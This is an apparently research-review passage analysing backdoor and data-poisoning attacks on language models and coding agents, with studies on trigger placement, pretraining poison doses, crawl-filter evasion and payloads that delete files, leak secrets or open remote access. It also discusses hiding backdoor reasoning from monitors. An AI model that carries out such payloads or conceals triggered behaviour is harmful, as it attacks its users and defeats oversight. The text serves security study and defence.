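In July 2026, the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear trained an open-weight model to write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this took ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) gives the same time and cost. The model kept producing the flaw in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, so the experiment tested how easily someone can corrupt a model, not a backdoor. Its ten examples are therefore not comparable with the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed.

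Other demonstrations did have triggers:

- Goldberg, in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, describes a very small Qwen model that steals credentials when the user asks for a particular everyday summary. The undated post from Chaos Labs gives no success rates.
- *Silent Sabotage*, an undated student-style project write-up, reports success rates near 100% with 2% of the data poisoned, on two older 7-billion-parameter models that act by writing and running code. The trigger was a phrase in the user's prompt. The backdoored models also scored far below cleanly trained ones on standard tests, at about 19 against 32 for one model and 22 against 43 for the other.
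- ProjectDiscovery, a security company, spent less than $50 on a model that made the Codex harness steal a project's secrets when a trigger phrase appeared. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, summarize its results as 100% success and no false triggers.
- Origin, another security company, published a model that leaked data by email when it worked on drug development. Here the trigger was a subject, not a phrase, and Antipov dates the work to before Paxton-Fear's.

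Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built their own backdoor in October 2026. If their model has a tool for running commands, it sends a secret to the attacker at the start of the conversation and then answers normally. Training took about three hours on a laptop. The model sent the secret in all 20 tests in which it was instructed not to. Someone who tried it in an ordinary chat window would see nothing wrong, because it would have no tool for running commands.

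The cost figures are believable because they agree with Mada's, but they cover only computing, and mostly for small models. They leave out the work of making a model good enough that people choose it over the original.

### Where a trigger can be, and what researchers have tested

The places overlap because an agent usually reads a file through a tool, so a trigger in the file's text also reaches the agent as a tool result.

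| Location | Who supplies it | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| File text | The project's programmers, and anyone whose changes they accept | Schuster and colleagues and Tran and colleagues in code completion; Mada in single edits, together with the path; Syros and colleagues in coding agents |
| File name | The same people | Syros and colleagues in coding agents |
| Path | The project for the inner folders, the user for the outer ones | Hu and colleagues in models with poisoned pretraining; part of the trigger for Mada |
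| Issue | Often anyone with an account | No direct test found; *Silent Sabotage* only imagines one |
| Commit history | Contributors to the project | No direct test found |
| Tool result | Whoever controls what the tool reads | Several teams in shopping, web browsing and customer service; Syros and colleagues in coding agents |
| Tool list | The harness, and services the user has connected | Haryati and Zychlinski; Syros and colleagues |
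| Date | The harness, from the computer's clock | Pallakonda and colleagues |

Commit messages and issues, the two untested locations, are probably not safe. Both are text in the context like any other, and nothing in the results for other locations suggests that a model would have trouble learning a trigger placed there. Testing issues is more urgent, because strangers can write them and users often give them to agents as tasks. The agent would then see the trigger near the start of its work, without having to find it.

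### What an attacker gains from using project content

An attacker who publishes a model can't control what its users type. If the trigger is a common phrase, many people will set it off, including testers, but perhaps nobody will type a rare one. Project content avoids this problem because the harness and tools add it to the model's context as soon as the user starts a job.

The trigger may also occur naturally. Mada's backdoor would work on the kernel without the attacker changing any of its code. A review of the project would therefore find nothing, and a filter could hardly remove the features that identify the code as part of the kernel. Formatting triggers are a little easier to deal with because a developer can change formatting automatically, but Tran and colleagues found that altering parts of the trigger style only partly weakened their attack.

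Triggers vary widely in how precisely they select victims. A project's own code or paths can identify that project alone, while a popular formatter selects everyone who uses it and a date selects everyone. A narrow trigger protects the attacker because few outsiders will see the payload. But it also concentrates the misbehaviour on the people best placed to notice a pattern, so the payload has to be subtle or rare.

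Ordinary tests can easily miss a narrow trigger. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of Python issues, so its scores can't reveal a backdoor triggered by the kernel's C code. Some triggers don't exist yet when the model is tested. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes work on models whose backdoors responded to news headlines from after their training data ended.

The intended victims have an advantage because they own the material that contains the trigger. CrowdStrike and Mada both advise companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. Such a test would set off the payload of a project-specific backdoor, although someone would still have to recognize it. Testing for a date trigger is even easier, since anyone can change the date that the harness reports.

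An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find in testing by requiring several conditions at once. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) demonstrated this with agents that operate a phone. In one case, the agent deleted files only if the user wanted to download an app and the agent had already scrolled. A coding agent's context offers many more combinations, such as a certain project, a certain tool and a date after release. If three independent conditions each hold in one test in ten, all three hold together in only one test in a thousand. Each added condition also gives the attacker fewer opportunities in real use.

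### What makes project content a worse trigger

An agent may never open the file that contains the trigger. The user's message, the date and the tool list always reach the model, and the working folder usually does. In Mada's test, the relevant code was already in the prompt, so the result doesn't account for triggers the agent never reads.

Long tasks may weaken the trigger even after the agent has read it. Mada's models received the kernel code just before writing their edit, and Tran and colleagues' models had only one script to process. Pallakonda and colleagues say they did not properly evaluate long, multi-step tool use. None of these teams measured the effect of placing thousands of lines of other material between the trigger and the chance to act on it. A harness that shortens its history might also drop the trigger. Both problems should affect a feature that recurs in every file,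 such as formatting or a project's paths, less than a single comment.

The most serious objection is that prompt injection is easier. Someone who can put text into a repository can often do harm without tampering with any model's training, as Zhu and colleagues did with their planted files. Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to influence the model at all. Check Point Research's *openai codex cli command injection vulnerability* describes a flaw that made Codex run commands from a project's settings files as soon as someone started it in that project.

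This objection is strong for backdoors with planted triggers, because the attacker needs access to both the training and the project, and access to the project may be enough by itself. It is much weaker for backdoors with natural triggers. Very few people can slip malicious text into the Linux kernel, because its maintainers review changes, but anyone can upload a fine-tuned model and hope that a kernel programmer uses it. A natural trigger also keeps working after developers fix the flaws that make injection easy.

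Attackers don't appear to have used this approach so far. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published in July, states that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is some evidence against crude backdoors, which would have misfired in front of many users, but weaker evidence against a backdoor triggered only by a single company's code.

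## October 2026: agent backdoors planted in pretraining text

In nearly all the attacks so far, the attacker either fine-tuned the model or got examples into someone else's fine-tuning data. Neither is easy against a company that trains its own models and guards its fine-tuning data. Such a company still pretrains on text from the open web, but researchers long neglected attacks on that stage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the cost of training a model from scratch to test an attack.

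It was also doubtful that such an attack would work, because the attacker's text has to get into the collection, there has to be enough of it to matter among billions of words, and its effect has to last through all later training. Work published between 2023 and 2026 weakened all three doubts without removing any of them.

### Getting text into the collection

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison training data. One, which NIST also describes, is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. For about $60 a year, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large image datasets.

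Text datasets are more often stored copies, so buying a domain later doesn't change their contents. The attacker has to alter a page just before someone copies it. Wikipedia makes its copies on a published schedule and goes through the articles in order, so the team could usually predict to within half an hour when it would copy a given article. A malicious edit made shortly beforehand stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. The team estimated that an attacker could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, ignoring the bans and rate limits that would hamper a real attempt on that scale. They also searched two image datasets for signs of the domain-buying attack and found none.

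Wikipedia is only a small part of modern training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. They studied the comment sections of ordinary websites instead, and multiplied the chances at each stage:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

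= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

This figure is for a page picked at random, but an attacker would skip pages without comments. On pages with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would then take about 6,300 comments, compared with the roughly 190,000 that the overall figure implies. But 4% is probably too high, because the team only simulated comments on saved copies of pages, so the estimate leaves out moderators, spam filters and sites that let only members comment.

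Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out online advertisements as a way to plant text in pretraining data, because most crawlers save a version of the page without the ad text. They also tested having another model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed odd strings and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims written in plain prose.

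In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, published in November 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that hostile text had already reached pretraining data. They traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run to waste crawlers' time or feed them false information. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many pretraining collections, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026. The team also searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a collection built from that archive, and found one page of machine-generated nonsense from one of the sites. A single page does no harm, and the tools don't plant backdoors, but their operators got text into the archive just by putting it on a website.

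### How many documents it takes

Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with clean data. Three of the four attacks they tried had measurable effects on the finished chatbots: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the private prompt after a trigger, and preferring one product or false fact over another. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive the later training. The gibberish attack still worked with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

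Researchers usually assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Anthropic calls this assumption unrealistic because larger models train on more text, so the attacker would have to plant more poisoned text as models grow. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to test whether the percentage matters.

For that study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more clean text, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, but kept the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, though these made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the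 largest model's.

This very simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether it would survive realistic later training, and they left backdoors that make agents take harmful actions for future work. In a smaller experiment with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

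### An agent trained on poisoned text

Hu and colleagues studied that question in October 2026. Hu's co-authors include Carlini, Jagielski, Rando and Yiming Zhang, who led the 2024 study, so the work continues that research and is not an independent check on it.

The team pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. It trained each on 100 billion tokens of text from FineWeb and poisoned 0.1% of that text in the main experiments. The attacker doesn't know how the developer will train or deploy the model.

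The team then played the developer and trained each model on clean data in three stages:

1. Fine-tuning on examples of shell commands, general questions and safe answers.
2. Preference training, in which the model learns to favour the safer of two answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks, with a program checking the results.

The payload was a fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one backdoor can serve many purposes.

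The finished models are agents only in a limited sense. In the tests, the model received one message and wrote one response, without exploring a project or reading real tool results. The team checked whether the response contained the harmful command but did not run the commands. Another model judged that 98.5% of a sample from one attack and 93.7% of a sample from the other would have worked.

### Showing the behaviour or stating it as a fact

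Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned document. The first is a demonstration, a made-up conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. Earlier attacks on pretraining used this form. The attacker doesn't know which chat format the developer will use, so the team wrote the conversations in 32 formats other than the developer's.

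The second, which they call a declaration, is ordinary technical writing that mentions the rule in passing, as if it were established practice. One example is written as a note about a routine infrastructure fix, in which a step at a certain path now fetches and runs a remote script. The document contains no conversation, so a filter that looks for chat transcripts won't find it.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter model, after all the clean training, declarations reached 92.7% with the more effective of two triggers, and demonstrations reached 3.2%. With the other trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

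According to the team, a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, and the developer's clean conversations then teach it a different way of responding to similar messages. A declaration instead teaches the model, as a fact, that a particular situation calls for a particular command. Clean fine-tuning teaches the model to use a shell but doesn't contradict that claim, so the model can still act on the claim in a format the poisoned documents never used.

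Two other experiments make this plausible. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed cheating on tasks but did not demonstrate it, and this changed how often the model cheated (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models often, though not always, genuinely believed facts they had learned from synthetic documents.

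But the October study did not test the explanation directly. Nobody asked the poisoned models whether the rule was true, or added clean documents that denied it. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, so the declarations' greater variety may explain part of the gap.

### Two triggers with very different results

The more effective trigger was a file path containing the name of a particular organization. Users would type such a path themselves when setting up that organization's software, so the attacker would not need to plant the trigger. After fine-tuning, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern.

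The other trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text. The team put it in a short block of text, such as a log excerpt, support ticket or chat message, and attached the block to an unrelated shell task. Of the two triggers, this one is closer to a trigger in a tool result, although the block was still part of the user's message. When the team instead inserted the string at a random point in the task, the result was about the same (12.5%, compared with 10.5% for the block).

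All these percentages count any success in 32 attempts. The table also gives the success rate for a single attempt. All the figures are averages over three training runs, measured for declarations after the last stage of training.

| Parameters | Path: any of 32 | Path: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
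| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the rare string in the largest model, p is 1.8% and the formula gives 44%. The measured figure is 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small set of prompts. Those prompts produced the command in about 17% of attempts (1.8 ÷ 10.5), and the other nine-tenths of prompts never produced it. For the path, p is 50.9% and the formula gives nearly 100%, but about 7% of the prompts never produced the command.

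Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds, arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This fairly measures what an attacker gains across many users, but the single-attempt rate is the better guide for one person running one task. That rate is roughly one in two for one result and one in 56 for the other.

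The experiment does not show whether a natural trigger works better than a planted one, or whether a trigger works better in the request than in the surrounding material, because the tasks differed too. The path appeared in requests to set something up, and the team's example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is close to what that user wanted. For the rare string, the team deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything, so the harmful command had nothing to do with the task. The study did not test the path in a log excerpt beside an unrelated task, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the trigger itself.

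### The controls

The clean models, one for each size, never produced the harmful command, even on setup requests where running a remote script might seem natural, so the poisoned documents must have caused it.

In the poisoned models, the backdoor almost never activated without the trigger, either on 300 ordinary shell tasks or on copies of the rare-string prompts in which a harmless identifier replaced the string.

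The study reports no matching control for the path, which would have given the poisoned models the same setup requests with another organization's path. Without it, the results don't show how much of the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the kind of request. A model that ran the attacker's script during any setup task would be more dangerous to users in general, but also much easier to discover. Mada's kernel experiment did include a control of this kind, using inputs that nearly matched the trigger.

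The backdoor barely changed scores on ordinary tests of ability. The backdoored 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On shell tasks, their output exactly matched the reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Exact matching is a harsh standard because most tasks have several good answers, but these were still weak agents.

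Testing the model before fine-tuning would not have been reliable either. For the path trigger in the largest model, the success rate after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. After fine-tuning, it was at least 83.8% in every run. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the tests, so the backdoor worked reliably only after the developer's own clean fine-tuning. The two later training stages barely changed the average success rate, which was 92.0% after fine-tuning, then 91.3% and 92.7%.

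### What 0.1% means in documents

Poisoned declarations made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. They averaged about 200 tokens each, so the main experiments used roughly 500,000 of them.

That is a lot of text to get into a training set from outside. All of Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the documents in Dolma 3, and the 6.5% of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could reach would be about 0.004%. Comments are too short to help much. If the average comment in Graf and colleagues' simulation is 50 tokens long, an attacker would need 2 million comments in the final data, which means posting about 50 million at a 4% survival rate.

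Publishing whole pages would be more efficient, but those pages also have to pass the filters. Hu and colleagues skipped this step by adding their documents to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it. Much of their poisoned text was written like technical documentation, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that only 0.3% of real technical documentation passed a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to publish about 170 million documents to get 500,000 through.

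These filters are a smaller obstacle than they sound because they depend more on format than content. They kept 13.0% of the false technical text from one of the anti-AI tools, which would bring the number down to about 4 million. In another test, the survival rate of nonsense pages rose from 16.4% to 91.9% when each paragraph ended with a full stop. The filtering software is public, so an attacker can adjust documents until they pass. Other collections have different filters, and a reconstruction of one of those filters kept 55.3% of the technical documentation.

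### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also tried much lower doses, always with declarations. They trained each model only once, and some on less text than in the main experiments. The table shows success in at least one of 32 attempts after the last stage of training.

| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
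| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Path | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | Path | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.0% |
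| 4 billion | Path | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

Four more runs with 250 documents, on the two smaller models, also gave 0.0%.

The paper's summary combines results for two different triggers in one sentence. The success rate of about 92% is for the path, while the finding that the attack still works at 0.0005% is for the rare string. In the low-dose runs, the path trigger never worked after the full training. The largest model, on which the path trigger had worked best, got only the 250-document dose in those runs.

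With 2,500 documents, the rare string produced the command on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in about 22 of 32,000 individual attempts. The same tasks without the string never produced it, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived. A success rate of about one in 1,400 is no use against a chosen victim. It could still be useful against a popular product, since a million encounters with the string would lead to about 700 infected machines.

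The other rows show how much chance is involved. The same 50,000 documents gave 0.8% in the largest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.6% in the smallest. The middle model averaged only 4.0% in the main experiments, which used ten times as many poisoned documents. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the data explains this pattern, and one run per setting is not enough to find out what does.

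The failures with 250 documents are compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 were enough, because the documents differed in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or about 420,000 in all, while Hu and colleagues' 250 documents came to only 50,000. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents came to 500,000 tokens, but a similar amount of text that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study left only a trace of a harmful action after full training. An action is also harder to learn than gibberish, and Souly and colleagues tested their models before any later training could weaken the effect.

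### Whether frontier models would be easier to poison

Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with each increase in model size, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Souly and colleagues' results are consistent with that expectation, since their 13-billion-parameter models needed no more poisoned documents than the small ones.

However, the trend is based on only three model sizes, and results varied widely between runs. After the full training, the path trigger's success rate in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs. The direction of the trend is believable, at least up to 4 billion parameters, but its slope is very uncertain.

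All three models were trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 170 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Frontier developers increase both model size and training data, and this experiment can't show what happens then. With 10 trillion training tokens, an attacker would need about 50 million poisoned documents like these if success depends on their share of the data, but still only 500,000 (0.001% of the data) if it depends on their number. Souly and colleagues' pretraining results and Pallakonda and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that it depends on the number, but nobody has tested this for an agent backdoor that has to survive later training.

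Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, with fine-tuning removing more of the poison's effect from their largest model than from their smallest. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another. Before fine-tuning, a poison rate of 0.1% made both the smallest and largest models choose the favoured brand about 19 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning, the effect fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

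Both studies could be right, because they differ in several ways. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference without a trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning on chat may have overwritten. Such fine-tuning may be less likely to overwrite a backdoor, because clean data rarely or never contains the trigger. Graf and colleagues also repeated only 40 short texts for each pair of brands, most of them in a question-and-answer form closer to the demonstrations Hu and colleagues used than to the declarations. Their largest model was smaller than Hu and colleagues' middle one. Still, the results conflict, so it isn't safe to assume that planted behavior generally persists more in larger models.

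The clean training was also light. For the 4-billion-parameter model, preference training took 25 minutes and reinforcement learning nine hours, after four and a half days of pretraining. A commercial coding agent goes through far more reinforcement learning on far harder tasks. That might remove the backdoor, or it might leave it intact if the trigger never appears during training. A more capable model may also have learned enough about computer security to recognize an unexplained remote script as suspicious. A 4-billion-parameter model that can barely write shell commands is unlikely to do so.

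Hu and colleagues also note that their pipeline had no midtraining, a gap that matters especially for coding agents. Good midtraining data could dilute the poison from the web, but midtraining data often includes commit histories, and one of the declarations in the study was written as a commit message. An attacker who got similar documents into midtraining would be planting them later in the process, among much less competing text.

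## November 2026: backdoors in current coding agents

Hu and colleagues had their backdoored models write one response to one message, and did not run the commands the models produced. In November 2026, Syros and colleagues tested backdoored models in the full agent loop, on ordinary tasks in real public projects, using popular harnesses. When the trigger appeared in a file's name or text, the models issued a harmful tool call and the harness ran it. This is the most direct test so far of a backdoor triggered by repository content.

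### A tampered model in a familiar harness

The three harnesses were Claude Code, Codex and Pi, an open-source alternative. Programmers mostly run Claude Code with Anthropic's models and Codex with OpenAI's, but the team connected them to two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The results therefore show what can happen when a programmer puts a downloaded model into a harness they already trust. They don't reveal a weakness in Claude or GPT.

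The team chose these sizes because people can run them on ordinary hardware. The models are small by late-2026 standards, but they can do useful work, unlike the agents of 2024. The larger one scored 54% on SWE-bench Verified before the tampering.

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model can't choose which harness the victim will run it in, but preparing for several is not hard. By running a harness with a model on their own machine, the attacker can read every prompt and tool result the harness sends, even if its source code is secret.

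The team tested three payloads. One deleted the files the agent was working on. Another changed the user's command-line settings so that every later command also went to the attacker, and the third gave an outsider a way to control the machine. Deleting the files ends the task, and the user will notice at once. The other two payloads don't interfere with the task, so the agent can finish it and report success.

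### What each part of the training contributes

The team started with about 2,400 recordings of a much larger Qwen model solving programming tasks in Claude Code, then added two kinds of altered copies of them.

The model learns the backdoor from the poisoned recordings. Each has the trigger, a made-up keyword, in one of the tool results and the payload in the agent's next turn. In the recordings for the two quieter payloads, the agent then continues the original task, so the model learns to do the same.

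The matched clean recordings are meant to teach the model to misbehave only when the keyword appears. Each one repeats the tool result from a poisoned recording without the keyword, followed by the normal next step. Without these recordings, the model might learn to misbehave after any search result or file listing that resembled one in a poisoned recording. Mada's near misses had the same purpose. In both cases, nobody trained a model without these examples to measure how much they help.

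Reinforcement learning on programming tasks comes last and repairs the damage that fine-tuning does to the model's coding.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar projects

The team first tested the models on new tasks from the collection it had used for training, then on five public projects it had not used in training. The table gives the attack success rate in Claude Code at two poison rates, before any reinforcement learning.

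| Model | Payload | 25% rate: familiar tasks | 25% rate: unseen projects | 50% rate: familiar tasks | 50% rate: unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Delete files | 95.3% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| 4 billion | Leak commands | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | Give outside access | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| 9 billion | Delete files | 100% | 49.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
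| 9 billion | Leak commands | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion | Give outside access | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

The lower rate was enough on familiar tasks. On unseen projects, it gave success rates between a third and two-thirds, and doubling it raised all of them above 84%. An attacker or researcher who tested only on familiar tasks would have badly overestimated the weaker backdoor, and most earlier agent studies tested on tasks much like their training data.

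When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the trigger. Only the smaller model at the lower rate had much trouble with the payload. It tried to leak commands in 41.3% of the runs on unseen projects but succeeded in only 32.7% because some of its commands were garbled.

The averages hide large differences between projects. In the next table, each range covers both models and all three payloads.

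| Project | What the user asked for | Where the trigger was | Success at 25% rate | Success at 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | List the files and explain the main ones | File name | 10–50% | 37–100% |
| dotenv | List the test files and describe how they are organized | File name | 13–72% | 77–100% |
| isarray | Read the README and main source file and summarize the project | File text | 15–100% | 100% |
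| typer | Find comments assigned to a certain person and do what they ask | File text | 60–100% | 100% |
| cli-spinners | Read two files and report the version and purpose | File text | 0–30% | 50–100% |

At the lower rate, the smaller model read the trigger in cli-spinners 60 times and never reacted. The isarray job was much like it, with the trigger also in a file that the agent opened and read, but there the same model deleted the files every time. The team doesn't explain the difference. Twenty repetitions give a good estimate for one job, but five jobs are a small sample of what programmers ask for, and the result for a sixth could have fallen almost anywhere in these ranges.

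File names worked somewhat less well as triggers than file text, averaging 82% against 94% at the higher rate. The difference may be chance, since one group had two projects and the other had three. But a file name clearly can work as a trigger, and it helps the attacker that the agent sees the name in a directory listing without opening the file.

These rates leave out runs in which the agent never saw the trigger. For the smaller model's command leak at the higher rate, counting every run lowers the figure from 94.8% to 85%. Most of the missing runs were in dotenv, where the agent saw the trigger in only 11 of 20 runs. The team also chose tasks that would lead the agent to the trigger, so it would probably miss the trigger more often in everyday work.

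The paper emphasizes long tasks, but its tests provide limited evidence about them. In four of the five jobs, the agent only had to read and describe something, and the team stopped every run after 30 turns or ten minutes. The poisoned recordings also had the payload immediately after the trigger. Nobody has yet shown that a cue an agent reads early in a job can set off an action fifty steps later.

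False triggers were rare. The payload appeared five times in 1,200 runs without the trigger, all from one version of the larger model working in left-pad. That version tried to give an outsider access in a quarter of its clean runs on that project. It may have learned to react to certain kinds of file listings, which is the mistake the matched clean recordings are meant to prevent.

### What a 50% poison rate means

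The 50% figure does not mean that half of the training data was poisoned. Syros and colleagues measure poison against the original clean recordings and then add one matched clean recording for each poisoned one. With N clean recordings and a poison rate ρ, the poisoned share of the whole mixture is

ρN / (N + ρN + ρN) = ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

The poisoned share is 25% at ρ = 50% and about 17% at ρ = 25%. One sentence in the paper could mean that recordings chosen for poisoning are removed from the ordinary clean set, which would make the shares about 33% and 20%. Either way, with 2,400 clean recordings, about 1,200 are poisoned at ρ = 50% and 600 at ρ = 25%.

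In BadAgent (2024), by contrast, half of the mixture really was poisoned, so the two studies' "50%" describe different doses.

These numbers are hard to connect with Pallakonda and colleagues' finding that a date-triggered backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned examples, even though 600 is below that threshold and 1,200 is above it. Pallakonda and colleagues tested on prompts like those in training, and here 600 recordings were already enough on familiar tasks. The clean set here also stayed fixed, so the number and share of poisoned recordings rose together, and the results don't show which of them made the backdoor carry over to new projects.

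### The model has to reason about the trigger

Both Qwen models write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned recordings, the agent openly notes in its reasoning that the trigger is present and that the payload should follow. After the payload, it notes that the job is done and returns to the task.

The team removed these remarks from the recordings for the command leak, at the higher poison rate, and trained the models again.

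| Model | Tasks | With the remarks | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Familiar | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 billion | Unseen projects | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion | Familiar | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| 9 billion | Unseen projects | 84.1% | 0.0% |

About 1,200 poisoned recordings now had almost no effect on unseen projects. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model has learned to act on what it has just written. The payload is a natural next step if the reasoning mentions the keyword, but if the reasoning discusses only the user's task, the model has to learn an exception to a very strong habit. The larger model learned to do this on tasks like those it had trained on, but did not generalize to unseen projects.

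The remarks are also a weakness, because anyone who reads the model's reasoning will see them. BadAgent's models exposed their backdoors in the same way. The final reply to the user still omits the payload, so the weakness matters only if a person or a program checks the reasoning while the agent works. Syros and colleagues cite research, some of it by members of their own team, in which poisoned models produced the attacker's output after reasoning that looked innocent. They suggest that similar gradual training could hide their backdoor too, but they haven't tried it.

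### Coding ability before and after

A model that codes badly won't attract users, so the team measured ordinary ability on SWE-bench Verified and on TerminalBench-Lite, a smaller set of command-line tasks. Each cell gives the average score across all runs, then the average excluding runs that hit the time limit. The tampered models are those with the command leak at the higher rate.

| Model | Test | Original model | After poisoned fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
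|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 / 42.8 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 35.6 / 58.4 |
| 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 / 51.8 | 38.1 / 49.7 | 40.9 / 51.1 |
| 9 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 / 51.3 | 35.8 / 50.5 | 36.5 / 57.8 |
| 9 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 / 59.2 | 47.4 / 56.9 | 47.3 / 57.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered the models' scores by 5 to 7 points, but the poison may have had little to do with the drop. The team cites work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered scores by about five points. It suspects that its own models learned to reason at length from their large teacher, which made them run out of time more often. A version fine-tuned only on the clean recordings would have shown how much the poison contributed, but the paper reports none.

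Reinforcement learning then recovered most or all of the loss in the smaller model, as the paper states. The paper makes the same claim for the larger model, but it holds only if timed-out runs are excluded. Over all runs, the larger model's SWE-bench score stayed 7 points below the original, and it regained less than one of the 5 points it had lost on the terminal tasks.

Excluding timeouts raises a slow model's score. On the terminal tasks, the larger model scored 36.5 with timeouts included and 57.8 without them, which can both be correct only if at least 37% of its runs timed out. The original model timed out in between 20% and 25% of its runs. A user would notice that the larger model takes too long more often.

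The team also notes that a backdoored model can beat the original, which would give people a reason to download it. When all runs are counted, this happened once, on the terminal tasks, where the smaller backdoored model scored 35.6 and its original scored 31.0. Judging from the published averages and timeout counts, this test had at most about 115 runs per model, so the 4.6-point gap could easily be chance. The comparison is also unfair, like Qiu and colleagues', because the original had received no extra training.

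The backdoor itself survived the training. Its success rate on unseen projects went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger. The ServiceNow team had predicted this in 2025. Syros and colleagues conclude that training on good behaviour is not an effective defence, but their training was brief, with no more than 200 different tasks. They didn't test the far longer reinforcement learning that a developer might use.

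### From one harness to another

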